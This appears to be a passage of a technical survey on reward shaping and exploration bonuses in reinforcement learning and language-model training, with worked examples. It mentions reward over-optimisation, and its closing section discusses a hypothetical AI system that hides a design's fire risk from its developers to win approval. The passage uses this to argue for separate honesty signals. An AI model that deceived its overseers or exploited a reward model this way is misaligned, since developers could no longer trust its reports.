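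In the column of squares, a reward of 0.25 for entering square 3 made the agent move between squares 2 and 3 forever. Suppose square 3 instead has a potential of 0.25 and every other square has a potential of 0. Moving from square 3 to square 2 then gives a reward of −0.25, and moving back gives 0.225. An agent that starts in square 3 and alternates forever gets a return of −0.25, while one that finishes gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Finishing is better by 1, as it was without the bonus.

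When an episode can end in different places, the last term can change which policy is best. If the top square had a potential of 2, an agent in square 1 would gain 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 by leaving at the top, where there is no task reward, but only 0.81 by walking down to the goal. Giving every final state a potential of 0 prevents this.

Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that any bonus that isn't a change in potential changes the best policy in some environment. A designer who knows more about the environment may still find another kind of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged.

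### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one, so it doesn't guarantee faster learning. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the optimal value function. In the column, this gives the three middle squares potentials of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Moving down from square 2 then gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, while moving up gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. In every square the best move gives a total of 0 and the other move gives less, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would walk straight to the goal.

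Using the optimal values as the potential is circular, because a designer who knew them would already have solved the task. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes this problem and proposes using the agent's current value estimates instead.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares an agent that receives a bonus based on a fixed potential with one that receives no bonus but starts with its Q-values raised by that potential. For several common algorithms, the two agents make the same updates from the same experience, and they behave identically under a broad range of rules for choosing actions. The potential is therefore a first guess at the values. The quality of that guess affects how quickly the agent learns, but not which policy is best.

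This makes potentials a fairly safe way to use unreliable advice. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes the potential from a model that processes images and text, and improves it during training. If the model misjudges how close the agent is to the goal, learning may slow down, but the best policy stays the same.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) compares a plain bonus based on distance with a potential based on the same distance, for an agent that had to cross a grid while seeing only the area around it. None of the 20 runs with the plain bonus learned the task, and the trained agents went in loops in almost every episode. In episodes that ran out of time, the plain bonus added up to between 11.0 and 11.5, compared with 2.05 to 2.50 when distance served as a potential. The researchers also predicted that shaping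 would help more when the agent saw a smaller area, but found no evidence that it did.

A potential-based bonus can leave the best policy unchanged without helping the agent learn it. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) tested three bonuses in Mountain Car, where a car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to reach a goal on the other. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps.

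| Use of the car's distance from the valley floor | Result |
|---|---|
| Current distance as a bonus | The car climbed further early on, then learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting |
| Current distance as a potential | The best policy stayed the same, but the agent learned no faster |
| Greatest distance so far as a potential | The agent reached the goal sooner |

Lidayan and colleagues suggest that the current distance failed as a potential because the car had to pay back its bonus each time it rolled downhill, which it must do to build momentum. The greatest distance so far never falls. (They smoothed it, since the car sometimes got further by luck than it could manage reliably.)

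### Repaying an exploration bonus

The greatest distance so far depends on the car's past, so the 1999 theorem doesn't cover it. Exploration bonuses have the same problem. A count-based bonus shrinks with every visit, while a potential defined only on squares always gives the same amount for the same move. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) makes this point about E3B and NovelD, two bonuses for novelty within the current episode. Neither is a change in potential, so either may alter the best policy.

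Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert such bonuses by making the agent repay them. It receives each bonus $F_n$ as usual until the last step of the episode, when it gets

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n+1-N}F_n$$

Suppose an episode has three steps, the discount is 0.9, and the agent receives bonuses of 1 and 0.5 in the first two steps. The last step then applies a penalty of 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9, or about 1.79. Discounted to the start of the episode, the bonuses total 1.45 and so does the penalty, so they cancel.

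Dividing by powers of $\gamma$ offsets the discounting of the deduction made for each past bonus when the episode ends, so the agent can't gain by delaying the end. Each future bonus will be cancelled by its own deduction. No action can therefore change the discounted total of bonuses and deductions, provided that the episode ends and that no bonus depends on what the agent does after receiving it. Prediction error and random network distillation meet this second condition, but empowerment doesn't.

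One large penalty at the end of an episode can mislead an agent early in training, because it may learn that the places where episodes end are bad, and these are often the places it most needs to explore. A normalised version first subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the bonuses and the final penalty both average about 0.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The bonus was $\alpha$ divided by the number of visits to a place in the current episode. The table gives the number of training steps, in millions, until the agent solved the task reliably, and then its average episode length after that point.

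| | α = 0.005 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2.95; 35.9 | Not solved | Not solved |
| Ordinary bonus | 1.46; 37.3 | 2.88; 60.5 | 6.07; 62.0 |
| Repaid bonus | 2.29; 37.1 | Not solved | Not solved |
| Repaid bonus, normalised | 1.67; 36.4 | 1.67; 51.8 | 1.26; 51.2 |

The last two columns also used a higher discount factor, which seems to have made the task harder. The normalised version was clearly the best there. With the smallest bonus, the ordinary version learned faster. Forbes and colleagues think the agent discovered too early that the bonuses were worthless.

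The method relies on the agent not learning that pursuing novelty gains it nothing. If the critic predicted the repayment perfectly, the agent would stop pursuing novelty. Forbes and colleagues therefore count the long delay before repayment as an advantage. But the bonus then encourages exploration only while the critic's predictions are wrong, so the prediction and exploration roles still conflict, even though the bonus doesn't change which policy is best.

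*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the reward. The designer must subtract each one exactly once, and never before the agent receives it. Subtracting it immediately cancels it, while waiting until the end of the episode gives the original method. The delay matters a great deal in long episodes because the amount subtracted grows with it. With a discount factor of 0.99, offsetting a bonus of 1 requires subtracting 1.11 after 10 steps and about 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

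### Rewarding what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues object to repayment at the end of an episode because information gathered in one episode remains useful in the next. Their alternative is a potential $\phi$ that depends on the agent's entire history $h$:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$$

This bonus applies the 1999 formula to a Bayes-adaptive problem, in which the state includes what the agent knows. A bonus is guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged if and only if it has this form. This theorem applies to meta-learning, in which an outer training process searches for an algorithm that learns well across many environments.

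In one test, the outer process trained an agent to play machines with two levers, one that paid out 90% of the time and one that paid out 10% of the time, with ten pulls per machine. The potential was the number of times the agent had pulled whichever lever paid out first. A bonus based on this potential helped the outer process find a good strategy sooner. Using the same number directly as a reward taught the agent to stick with that lever even when it was the 10% one.

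For ordinary training of a single policy, the guarantee is weaker and requires a potential that is bounded and never falls. Such a potential eventually almost stops rising, and from then on the bonus can't make a worse policy look better by more than a tiny amount.

Suppose only one of 100 levers pays, and the potential is the number of different levers tried. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that has tried $k$ levers gets a bonus of $0.9(k+1)-k$ for pulling a new lever and $0.9k-k$ for pulling an old one, so the bonus for a new lever is always 0.9 higher. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gives a bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer affects its choice. In Lidayan and colleagues' experiment, an agent with this bonus tried more levers than one without it and still settled on the lever that paid. An agent rewarded for the variety of its last ten pulls kept switching away from that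 lever.

Visit counts and information gain suit this scheme because they accumulate. Prediction error suits it less well because it can rise and fall. Lidayan and colleagues propose splitting the prediction-error bonus into two potentials: the error of a fixed model in the current state, and the best accuracy the learning model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. An agent watching a screen of static would then earn no further bonus.

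### Correcting only the bonuses that do harm

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tested the methods that subtract the bonus later in the episode on *Montezuma's Revenge*, along with one that gradually reduces the bonus to 0. None did better than the ordinary bonus from random network distillation. The very large subtractions in long episodes may be part of the reason.

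They also prove that the bonus doesn't have to be fully taken back later. The total bonus can depend on the agent's actions as long as it doesn't change which actions are best. Their method, ADOPS, predicts the task return and the bonus return separately to find the cases where the bonus would change which actions are best, and adjusts it only in those cases.

Suppose the best action has a task value of 1 and leads to later bonuses totaling 0.3, for a total of 1.3. Another action has a task value of 0.8, gives an immediate bonus of 0.9 and leads to no later bonuses, for a total of 1.7. ADOPS reduces the 0.9 to just under 0.5. If the bonus had been 0.4, the total would have been 1.2, and ADOPS would not have changed the bonus.

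ADOPS outperformed the ordinary bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, and it doesn't need episodes that end. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes ADOPS as replacing a restriction on the bonus with a correction made during training. The ideal correction uses the exact values of the best policy, but an agent that is still learning has only its critics' estimates, so it may correct the wrong bonuses.

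### A constraint on the task return

Chen and colleagues leave the bonus as it is and constrain the policy. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization or EIPO, looks for

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{E+I}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_E(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_E(\pi')$$

where $J_{E+I}$ is the expected mixed return and $J_E$ the expected task return. If a program could enforce this exactly, the bonus would only choose among policies that were already the best at the task.

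Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy, $\pi_E$, for the task and uses its return instead. A multiplier $\alpha$, which can't be negative, turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi_E}\ J_{E+I}(\pi)+\alpha\,\big[J_E(\pi)-J_E(\pi_E)\big]$$

Collecting terms shows that the mixed policy $\pi$ trains on $(1+\alpha)\,r^E+r^I$, where $r^I$ already includes the bonus weight. A larger $\alpha$ therefore makes the bonus count for less. The program adjusts it with a step size $\beta$, using an estimate of the difference in task return:

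$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha-\beta\,\big[J_E(\pi)-J_E(\pi_E)\big]$$

In the left-right example, a screen of random digits kept giving a weighted bonus of 1.125 and going left gave a task reward of 1, so the agent never left the screen. Suppose $\alpha$ starts at 0, $\beta$ is 0.05 and the program compares task rewards per step. The mixed policy gets 0 at the screen and the task policy gets 1, so each update raises $\alpha$ by 0.05. After three updates, the mixed policy's reward for going left is 1.15, which exceeds the bonus of 1.125, so it leaves the screen.

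If the mixed policy finds task reward that the task policy has missed, the difference is positive, so $\alpha$ falls and the bonus has more influence. EIPO can increase exploration this way only because its constraint uses the task policy's return as an imperfect substitute for the true best return, which no policy can beat.

The two policies take turns:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the task policy trains on the recorded data.
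2. When this brings no further progress, the task policy plays and the mixed policy trains.
3. When that stops helping too, the program updates $\alpha$ and returns to step 1.

Switching between the two policies after every update hurt performance, perhaps because neither had enough time to train. Each policy learns from the other's data through importance weights, which EIPO clips on the assumption that the two policies behave similarly. Having similar policies was not enough for the decoupled agent, which lacked the constraint.

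### How EIPO performed

In Chen and colleagues' corridor task, randomly placed dots draw agents away from the goal. The multiplier fell for roughly the first 500,000 frames, which gave the bonus more influence. It levelled off as the agent began to find the goal, then rose after about a million frames. EIPO did better than the mixed reward and slightly better than the task reward alone, possibly because some agents without a bonus never found the goal.

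Across 61 Atari games, EIPO had a 0.65 probability of scoring higher than training on the task reward alone (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), compared with 0.49 for the plain mixture. This probability doesn't measure the size of the improvement. In the games where the plain mixture had beaten the task reward alone, EIPO's average was close to that of the rescaled mixture, and their confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. EIPO's advantage therefore came mainly from not lowering scores in games where the bonus wasn't needed.

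EIPO also matched or beat both the mixed reward and the task reward alone on a set of simulated movement tasks. On several Atari games, EIPO, whose multiplier changes during training, beat mixtures with a constant weight that Chen and colleagues had tuned for each game.

The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced random network distillation with ICM, a bonus for prediction error, and kept the same starting multiplier and step size. They didn't test whether this was because ICM is a worse bonus or because EIPO needs new settings for each bonus. If EIPO does need new settings each time, it replaces one tuning problem with another.

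### Choosing between the two

| | Potential-based bonuses | EIPO |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | The best policy stays the same, under each method's conditions | None for the practical algorithm |
| Main assumptions | A potential of 0 at the end, or an episode long enough to explore and short enough to repay; for ADOPS, accurate critics | Two similar policies, and a task policy good enough to set the standard |
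| Extra cost | Almost none for repayment; ADOPS needs two forecasts | A second policy and value function, plus settings for the multiplier |
| Evidence | Mostly small environments; ADOPS on *Montezuma's Revenge* | 61 Atari games and simulated movement tasks |

Forbes and colleagues present the guarantee and the low computing requirements as the main advantages of repayment over EIPO. But the guarantee only concerns which policy is best under the reward, and an agent with limited training may never reach that policy. A bonus of 0 has the same guarantee and doesn't help in *Montezuma's Revenge*. There is better evidence that EIPO helps within a fixed amount of training, at least with one bonus. When Forbes and colleagues introduced ADOPS, they compared it with the ordinary bonus and the earlier methods that preserve the best policy, but not with EIPO.

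Both approaches also assume the task reward is correct. If a learned reward makes staying at an instrumental goal the best policy, a potential-based bonus keeps that policy best, and EIPO's multiplier rises whenever exploration leads the agent away from it.

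## Reward and exploration in training language models

EIPO and potential-based bonuses take the task reward as given. For a language model, this reward is usually either a learned prediction of what people would prefer or the result of a check by a simple program. Exploration means trying answers that the model would rarely write.

### A reward model or a checker

Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. In online training, the updated language model writes new pairs for people to judge, and developers repeat the process. Offline training uses one fixed set of judgements.

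The second step includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the version that existed before this training. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$J(r,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the answers that the trained model writes. The best policy has a simple form, in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1:

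$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Suppose the reference model gives one answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that answer scores 0.5 higher than each of the others. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives it 13% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.05$, 96% of the time. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answer that people have already judged, where the reward model is most reliable, but this also discourages exploration.

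A checker is a program that gives a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise, for example by comparing the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer. Developers sometimes use a much smaller penalty with a checker, or none, because comparing two numbers doesn't become less accurate as the model changes.

The reward model serves all three roles in the loop. It predicts people's choices in the first step and provides the objective in the second. In the third, it influences which answers people judge next, because the language model trained with its rewards writes those answers. Lambert points out in *The Nature of Preferences* that reinforcement learning assumes the same action in the same state earns the same reward, whereas people's preferences drift, even while they label a long series of examples. The reward model should follow that drift to predict choices well, but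 it should stay fixed to serve as an objective.

### Try B, give A

Suppose the reward model estimates the quality of answer A at 0.7 ± 0.05 and answer B at 0.6 ± 0.3. A system that explores by scoring each answer at the top of its range gives A 0.75 and B 0.9, so it tries B. In deployment, a cautious system can use the bottom of the range instead, which gives A 0.65 and B 0.3, so it returns A.

Both are right. If the margins are standard deviations of independent, normally distributed errors, B has a 37% chance of being the better answer. Trying B lowers the score by 0.1 on average. If judges then revealed both true scores, giving the better answer after that would raise the average score from 0.7 to about 0.78, so two more uses would make up for the loss. A deployer who will collect no more judgements gets none of that benefit.

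No single score for B suits both deployment and training. If the reward model scores B at 0.9, the deployer gives B to users. If it scores B at 0.6, training on that score does not encourage the policy to try B.

Caution matters even more when training searches through many answers. Suppose 100 answers all deserve 0.6, and the reward model's error on each has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 0.85 on average, which beats a well-tested answer that deserves 0.8. Reward over-optimisation arises this way, as the policy finds answers that the reward model overrates and the predicted score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls. Subtracting two standard deviations from each estimate would lower the overrated answer to about 0.65, but a well-tested answer with an error standard deviation of 0.01 would still score 0.78.

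Uncertainty about an answer's reward should raise its score in online training and lower it in offline training. If a reward model overrates an answer during online training, people soon judge that answer and the next reward model scores it lower. Offline training collects no new judgements, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

### One sign for optimism or caution

Calculating an error margin for every possible answer is very hard with a large network. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid the calculation by changing how they fit the reward model:

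$$\min_r\ \ \ell(r,\mathcal D)\;-\;\text{sign}\cdot\alpha\,\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$$

The first term, $\ell$, measures how badly the reward function fits the recorded choices $\mathcal D$. The second is the value that the best policy would achieve under that reward function, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. The sign is +1 in online training and −1 in offline training. Among reward functions that fit the choices about equally well, online training favors those under which the best policy would achieve a high value, and offline training favors those under which it would achieve a low one.

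People's choices reveal only the differences between answers' scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged but raises the promised value by 5, so the second term could grow without limit. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring the scores of answers from a fixed "calibration policy" to average 0.

Suppose the calibration policy always gives A, so A scores 0, and the choices put B at −0.1, give or take 0.3. In a simplified version, the misfit is $(r_B+0.1)^2/(2\times 0.3^2)$, and the second term pulls B's score up online and down offline with a constant strength of 2. The best fit then moves by 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, to 0.08 online and −0.28 offline, so the online policy favours B and the offline policy favours A. If the margin on B had been 0.05, its score would have moved by only 0.005. The least certain scores therefore move furthest, even though the method never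 calculates the margin.

This depends on choosing familiar answers for calibration. If the calibration policy always gave B, the online term would raise A's score instead.

Rearranging the formula for the best policy expresses the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. The same weights then predict judgements, represent the objective and generate the next answers. In DPO, Cen and colleagues' extra term makes calibration answers less likely in online training and more likely in offline training. They prove guarantees for linear reward functions and report better results in summarising posts and answering science questions.

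Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, explain why online training needs a deliberate push. In ordinary online DPO, the current policy writes both answers in each pair, so an answer it almost never gives almost never reaches a judge. They construct a case with just two possible answers in which, with at least some fixed probability, every policy falls short of the best by at least 1/8 for the first

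$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That is about 260 rounds for $\beta = 0.02$ and about 134,000 for $\beta = 0.01$. A weak penalty makes even an extremely rare answer worth learning, but the policy first has to write it.

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) takes one answer in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference model. It adds one term to the DPO loss, which lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, leaving more for other answers. XPO provably finds a nearly optimal policy efficiently, even when the reference model rarely gives good answers, provided the problem meets certain conditions on how hard it is to explore. In a small first experiment, it matched the performance of other versions of DPO with significantly fewer preference judgements.

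### A bonus that cancels out

A bonus of this type can also have no effect whatsoever. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove this for a reward model that receives a bonus equal to $\max_\pi J(r,\pi)$ during its training, without the calibration requirement. For a single prompt, this maximum equals

$$\beta\log\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

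Replacing $r$ with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, as DPO does, turns the average into $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}]$. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, and the new policy gives them 30% and 70% of the time. The average is then 0.8 × (0.3/0.8) + 0.2 × (0.7/0.2) = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1. It is 1 for any other policy as well, because a policy's probabilities add up to 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bonus is the same for every policy, and reward models trained with and without it lead to the same policies.

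If the penalty uses certain other measures of distance between policies, the bonus does harm by pushing the policy towards answers the reference model already gives often.

The cancellation depends on dropping the part of the reward that varies only with the prompt. Cen and colleagues' calibration requirement fixes that part, so their bonus doesn't cancel. Li and colleagues object that the practical version of that method replaces the calibration answers with answers people rejected, whose scores needn't average 0. They accept that both earlier methods can work in practice, and show that the terms those methods actually use are special cases of their own correction.

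The corrected bonus falls as the policy becomes more likely to repeat the reference model's answers. Its simplest form under the KL penalty is the average of $-\pi(y\mid x)$ over those answers. In the example, it pushes A's probability down with a strength of 0.8 and B's with a strength of 0.2, so probability moves from A to B. The program computes the bonus only from existing answers that the judge rejected, so that preferred answers don't become less likely.

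Li and colleagues tested three forms of the bonus on two language models, using a reward model instead of human judges. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the trained model beat its starting version under the KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| With the bonus that cancels | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| Value-incentivized preference optimization | 78.6 | 71.6 |
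| Corrected bonus, three forms | 79.7–81.0 | 74.3–75.0 |

The gains over plain DPO are small, at 1.2 to 2.6 points. They may be partly due to selection, because Li and colleagues report the best result from several bonus weights and plain DPO has no such weight to tune. Answer variety barely changed. The share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.270 with DPO and between 0.269 and 0.274 with the bonuses.

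The bonus helped more on problems that needed exploration. In a test with a checker, Li and colleagues started with 17,000 maths problems and removed the 5,000 that the reference model could solve within two attempts. After training on the rest, they counted how often at least one of 16 attempts at a new problem was correct.

| Test | DPO | Corrected bonus, three forms |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8% | 92.8–93.0% |
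| OlympiadBench | 57.8% | 64.6–65.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2% | 28.2–29.5% |

The three forms needed bonus weights of 50, 0.05 and 0.000005 in this test. The weight is as hard to guess for language models as it was for Atari games.

### When a bonus of 0.01 becomes full-sized

Many developers who train with checkers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward takes the place of a critic's forecast. The advantage of answer $i$, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is

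$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If all four answers in a group are correct and score 1, their advantages are all zero and the checker's reward provides no training signal. If two of them then receive a bonus of 0.01, the mean becomes 1.005 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the advantages are +1 for the answers with the bonus and −1 for those without. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation get ±0.87.) A group with two correct and two wrong answers and no bonus has the same advantages, so the 0.01 bonus counts as much as correctness does in that group.

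Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general rule for groups in which every answer earns the same main reward. If the bonus is $\lambda b_i$ and $s_b$ is the standard deviation of the $b_i$, then

$$A_i=\frac{b_i-\bar b}{s_b+\epsilon/\lambda}$$

where $\epsilon$, here one millionth, prevents division by zero. In the example, cutting the weight from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the advantage only from 0.9998 to 0.998. The weight matters again as soon as the main rewards differ. If two of the four answers are wrong and one of the two correct answers gets the bonus, the correct answers' advantages are 1.01 and 0.99.

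The bonus therefore has about 100 times as much influence in a group where every answer is correct as in a group with both correct and incorrect answers. As the model improves, more groups become all-correct, so the bonus may gain influence during training, whereas an exploration bonus should fade.

The amplified signal can still be useful. Gwak and Ritter trained a small model on 30 competition problems without the solutions, treating the most common answer in each group as correct. Adding a bonus for confidence, given only to answers that matched the most common one, raised average accuracy on four tests by about 2 points over the same training without it. One of the tests consisted of the 30 training problems. This bonus has the opposite sign from a curiosity bonus, since it rewards the model for being sure. It can also strengthen a mistake when all the answers in a group are the same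 wrong answer.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares GRPO with two common variants. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the bonus in the four-answer example gives advantages of only ±0.005. DAPO discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, so the bonus has no effect in those groups, as long as the program applies this rule to correctness rather than total reward.

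*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy, not their size. It describes a method that replaces scores with ranks, but this puts adjacent scores one rank apart even if they differ by only 0.001.

### Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards before normalising also hides differences between groups. Suppose a model writes two answers, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format. Totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2.

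*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalises each reward within its group before adding the results. The totals of 0 and 2 now give advantages of −1.41 and 1.41. Finally, the method rescales the advantages across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as developers add rewards.

Normalising the two rewards separately doesn't solve the problem of the 0.01 bonus, and without weights it makes the problem worse. Suppose three answers are correct and the fourth is wrong but unusual enough to earn the bonus. After normalisation, the wrong answer gets −1.73 for correctness and +1.73 for the bonus. These cancel, so training no longer discourages it.

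Liu and colleagues apply their weights after group normalisation, as does *CorrGRPO* (2026), a later method that adjusts for correlations between rewards. A weight of 0.01 in that position does make the bonus small. The table leaves out the rescaling across the batch, which would make the bonus large again only if the answers in nearly every group were all correct or all wrong.

| Method | Four correct, two with the bonus: advantages | Three correct, one wrong with the bonus: advantage of the wrong answer |
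|---|---|---|
| GRPO | ±1 | −1.73 |
| Dr. GRPO | ±0.005 | −0.74 |
| DAPO, filtering by correctness | None, group discarded | −1.73 |
| GDPO, no weights | ±1 | 0 |
| GDPO, weight of 0.01 on the bonus | ±0.01 | −1.71 |

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO with rewards for format and length, not exploration. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to use software tools, GDPO gave 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. In five runs of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format.

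In maths, they rewarded a larger model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments). These are its results on AIME, a hard competition:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

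Brevity is easier to learn than correctness, so the model learned it first, and accuracy fell. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Accuracy rose above its starting level only when separate normalisation was combined with a length reward for correct answers.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, also recommends giving extra rewards only for correct answers. It describes four training runs that normalised every reward separately, none of which beat an earlier baseline, and attributes two of the failures to a diluted correctness signal. But one run crashed and another ran out of memory, so the four runs are weak evidence against normalising rewards separately.

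A serious drawback of giving an exploration bonus only to correct answers is that no answer gets the bonus when every answer in a group is wrong, even though these are the problems on which the model most needs to try something new.

### Paying for variety within a group

Many exploration methods from 2025 and 2026 reward answers for differing from the others in their group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes several. DARLING multiplies an answer's quality by its distance in meaning from the others. Outcome-based exploration adds a bonus for novelty between pairs of answers. Other methods reward answers that are rare in the group or count the different strategies among the correct answers.

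GRPO works against all such bonuses. Suppose the model writes two answers of equal quality and both earn a bonus because they differ. The bonus raises both rewards and their average by the same amount, so both advantages are 0, as they would be if the model had written the same answer twice.

In larger groups, an unusual answer raises the other answers' bonuses as well as its own. This should count in its favour, but GRPO subtracts the group's average, so it counts against it. For a group of $K$ answers, a bonus for differences between pairs keeps only

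$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}$$

of its proper weight, which is 0 for two answers, a third for four and three sevenths for eight.

Gao and colleagues correct this with Team-GRPO, which credits an answer with what it adds to the group. If $R(G)$ is the group's total reward and $R(G\setminus k)$ the total recalculated without answer $k$, then

$$A_k=R(G)-\frac{K}{K-1}\,R(G\setminus k)$$

Suppose three of four answers are identical, the fourth is different, and each earns a bonus equal to the share of the other answers that differ from it. The bonuses add up to 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2. Without the fourth answer they would add up to 0, so the fourth has an advantage of 2. Being the only correct answer would give it an advantage of 1. GRPO without the division by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of 0.5 for being different and 0.75 for being the only correct answer. GRPO therefore gives variety a third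 of the weight it should have relative to correctness.

Gao and colleagues calculated where training would settle in small problems with a known solution. The table gives GRPO's group reward at that point as a percentage of Team-GRPO's.

| Reward | 2 answers | 4 answers | 8 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality times distance (DARLING) | 83 | 90 | 96 |
| Correctness times number of strategies | 67 | 53 | 44 |
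| Only valid answers that are unique in the group | 3 | 94 | 40 |
| One unit, shared by all the correct answers | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A larger bonus weight can compensate in some cases. With four answers and a simple bonus for differences between pairs, tripling the weight compensates exactly. No weight works with two answers, and none fully corrects a bonus like DARLING's, which multiplies distance by quality.

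They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on open-ended requests, using a DARLING-type reward. With two answers per group, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers in ten attempts from 4.33 to 2.65, while Team-GRPO raised it slightly to 4.56. The GRPO model output 23 in seven of ten attempts when asked for a random prime between 1 and 50. Raising the diversity weight made the GRPO model collapse faster, because the weight only magnified differences in quality. With eight answers per group, GRPO ended at 3.51 distinct answers and Team-GRPO at 4.55.

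The quality of a single answer rose from 7.58 to 9.04 with GRPO, but only to 8.51 with Team-GRPO. The smaller gain is acceptable if people want varied answers. But if variety is only a means of finding better answers during training, the bonus has a problem common to mixed rewards. It never fades, so the finished model's answers stay varied but are somewhat worse. A separate policy could learn the best single answer from the varied ones, but Gao and colleagues didn't test this.

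## Separate training signals and the safety of the agent

Besides lowering performance, a shared reward can make an agent less safe. If an agent receives a single reward for both finishing a project and reporting on it, false reports may earn more reward than true ones.

### Planning and speaking

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines a future AI system that designs solar panels. One part of its network searches for designs, and another chooses what to say to its developers. He argues that the speaking part should have its own reward, which depends on how clearly and honestly it communicates and not at all on the panel.

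Suppose the system has a design that might catch fire, and it gets a reward of 10 if the developers approve the design. They approve it 20% of the time if they hear about the risk and 90% if they don't.

| What the speaking part is trained on | Reports the risk | Hides the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 2 | 9 |
| Approval, plus 5 for an accurate report | 7 | 9 |
| Only the 5 for an accurate report | 5 | 0 |

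With a shared reward, the bonus for accuracy must exceed 7 for honesty to be the agent's better choice, and it would have to exceed 70 if approval were worth 100. With a separate signal for accuracy, honesty is the better choice however valuable the project is.

Byrnes's argument assumes that developers won't get the agent's motivation exactly right. He accepts that one signal would be enough if they could, because an agent that wanted to build panels only to help people would also tell them the truth. But he expects the motivation to stay slightly wrong, and thinks it will certainly be wrong during training, when the agent is still learning that people exist. Small errors can matter a great deal, as in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example.

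He also assumes that an agent too eager to build the panel would use what it says to get the panel built. This is plausible for an agent that plans ahead, because speaking is an action whose consequences it can consider. An agent without foresight would learn to do this only after it had misled someone and been rewarded for it.

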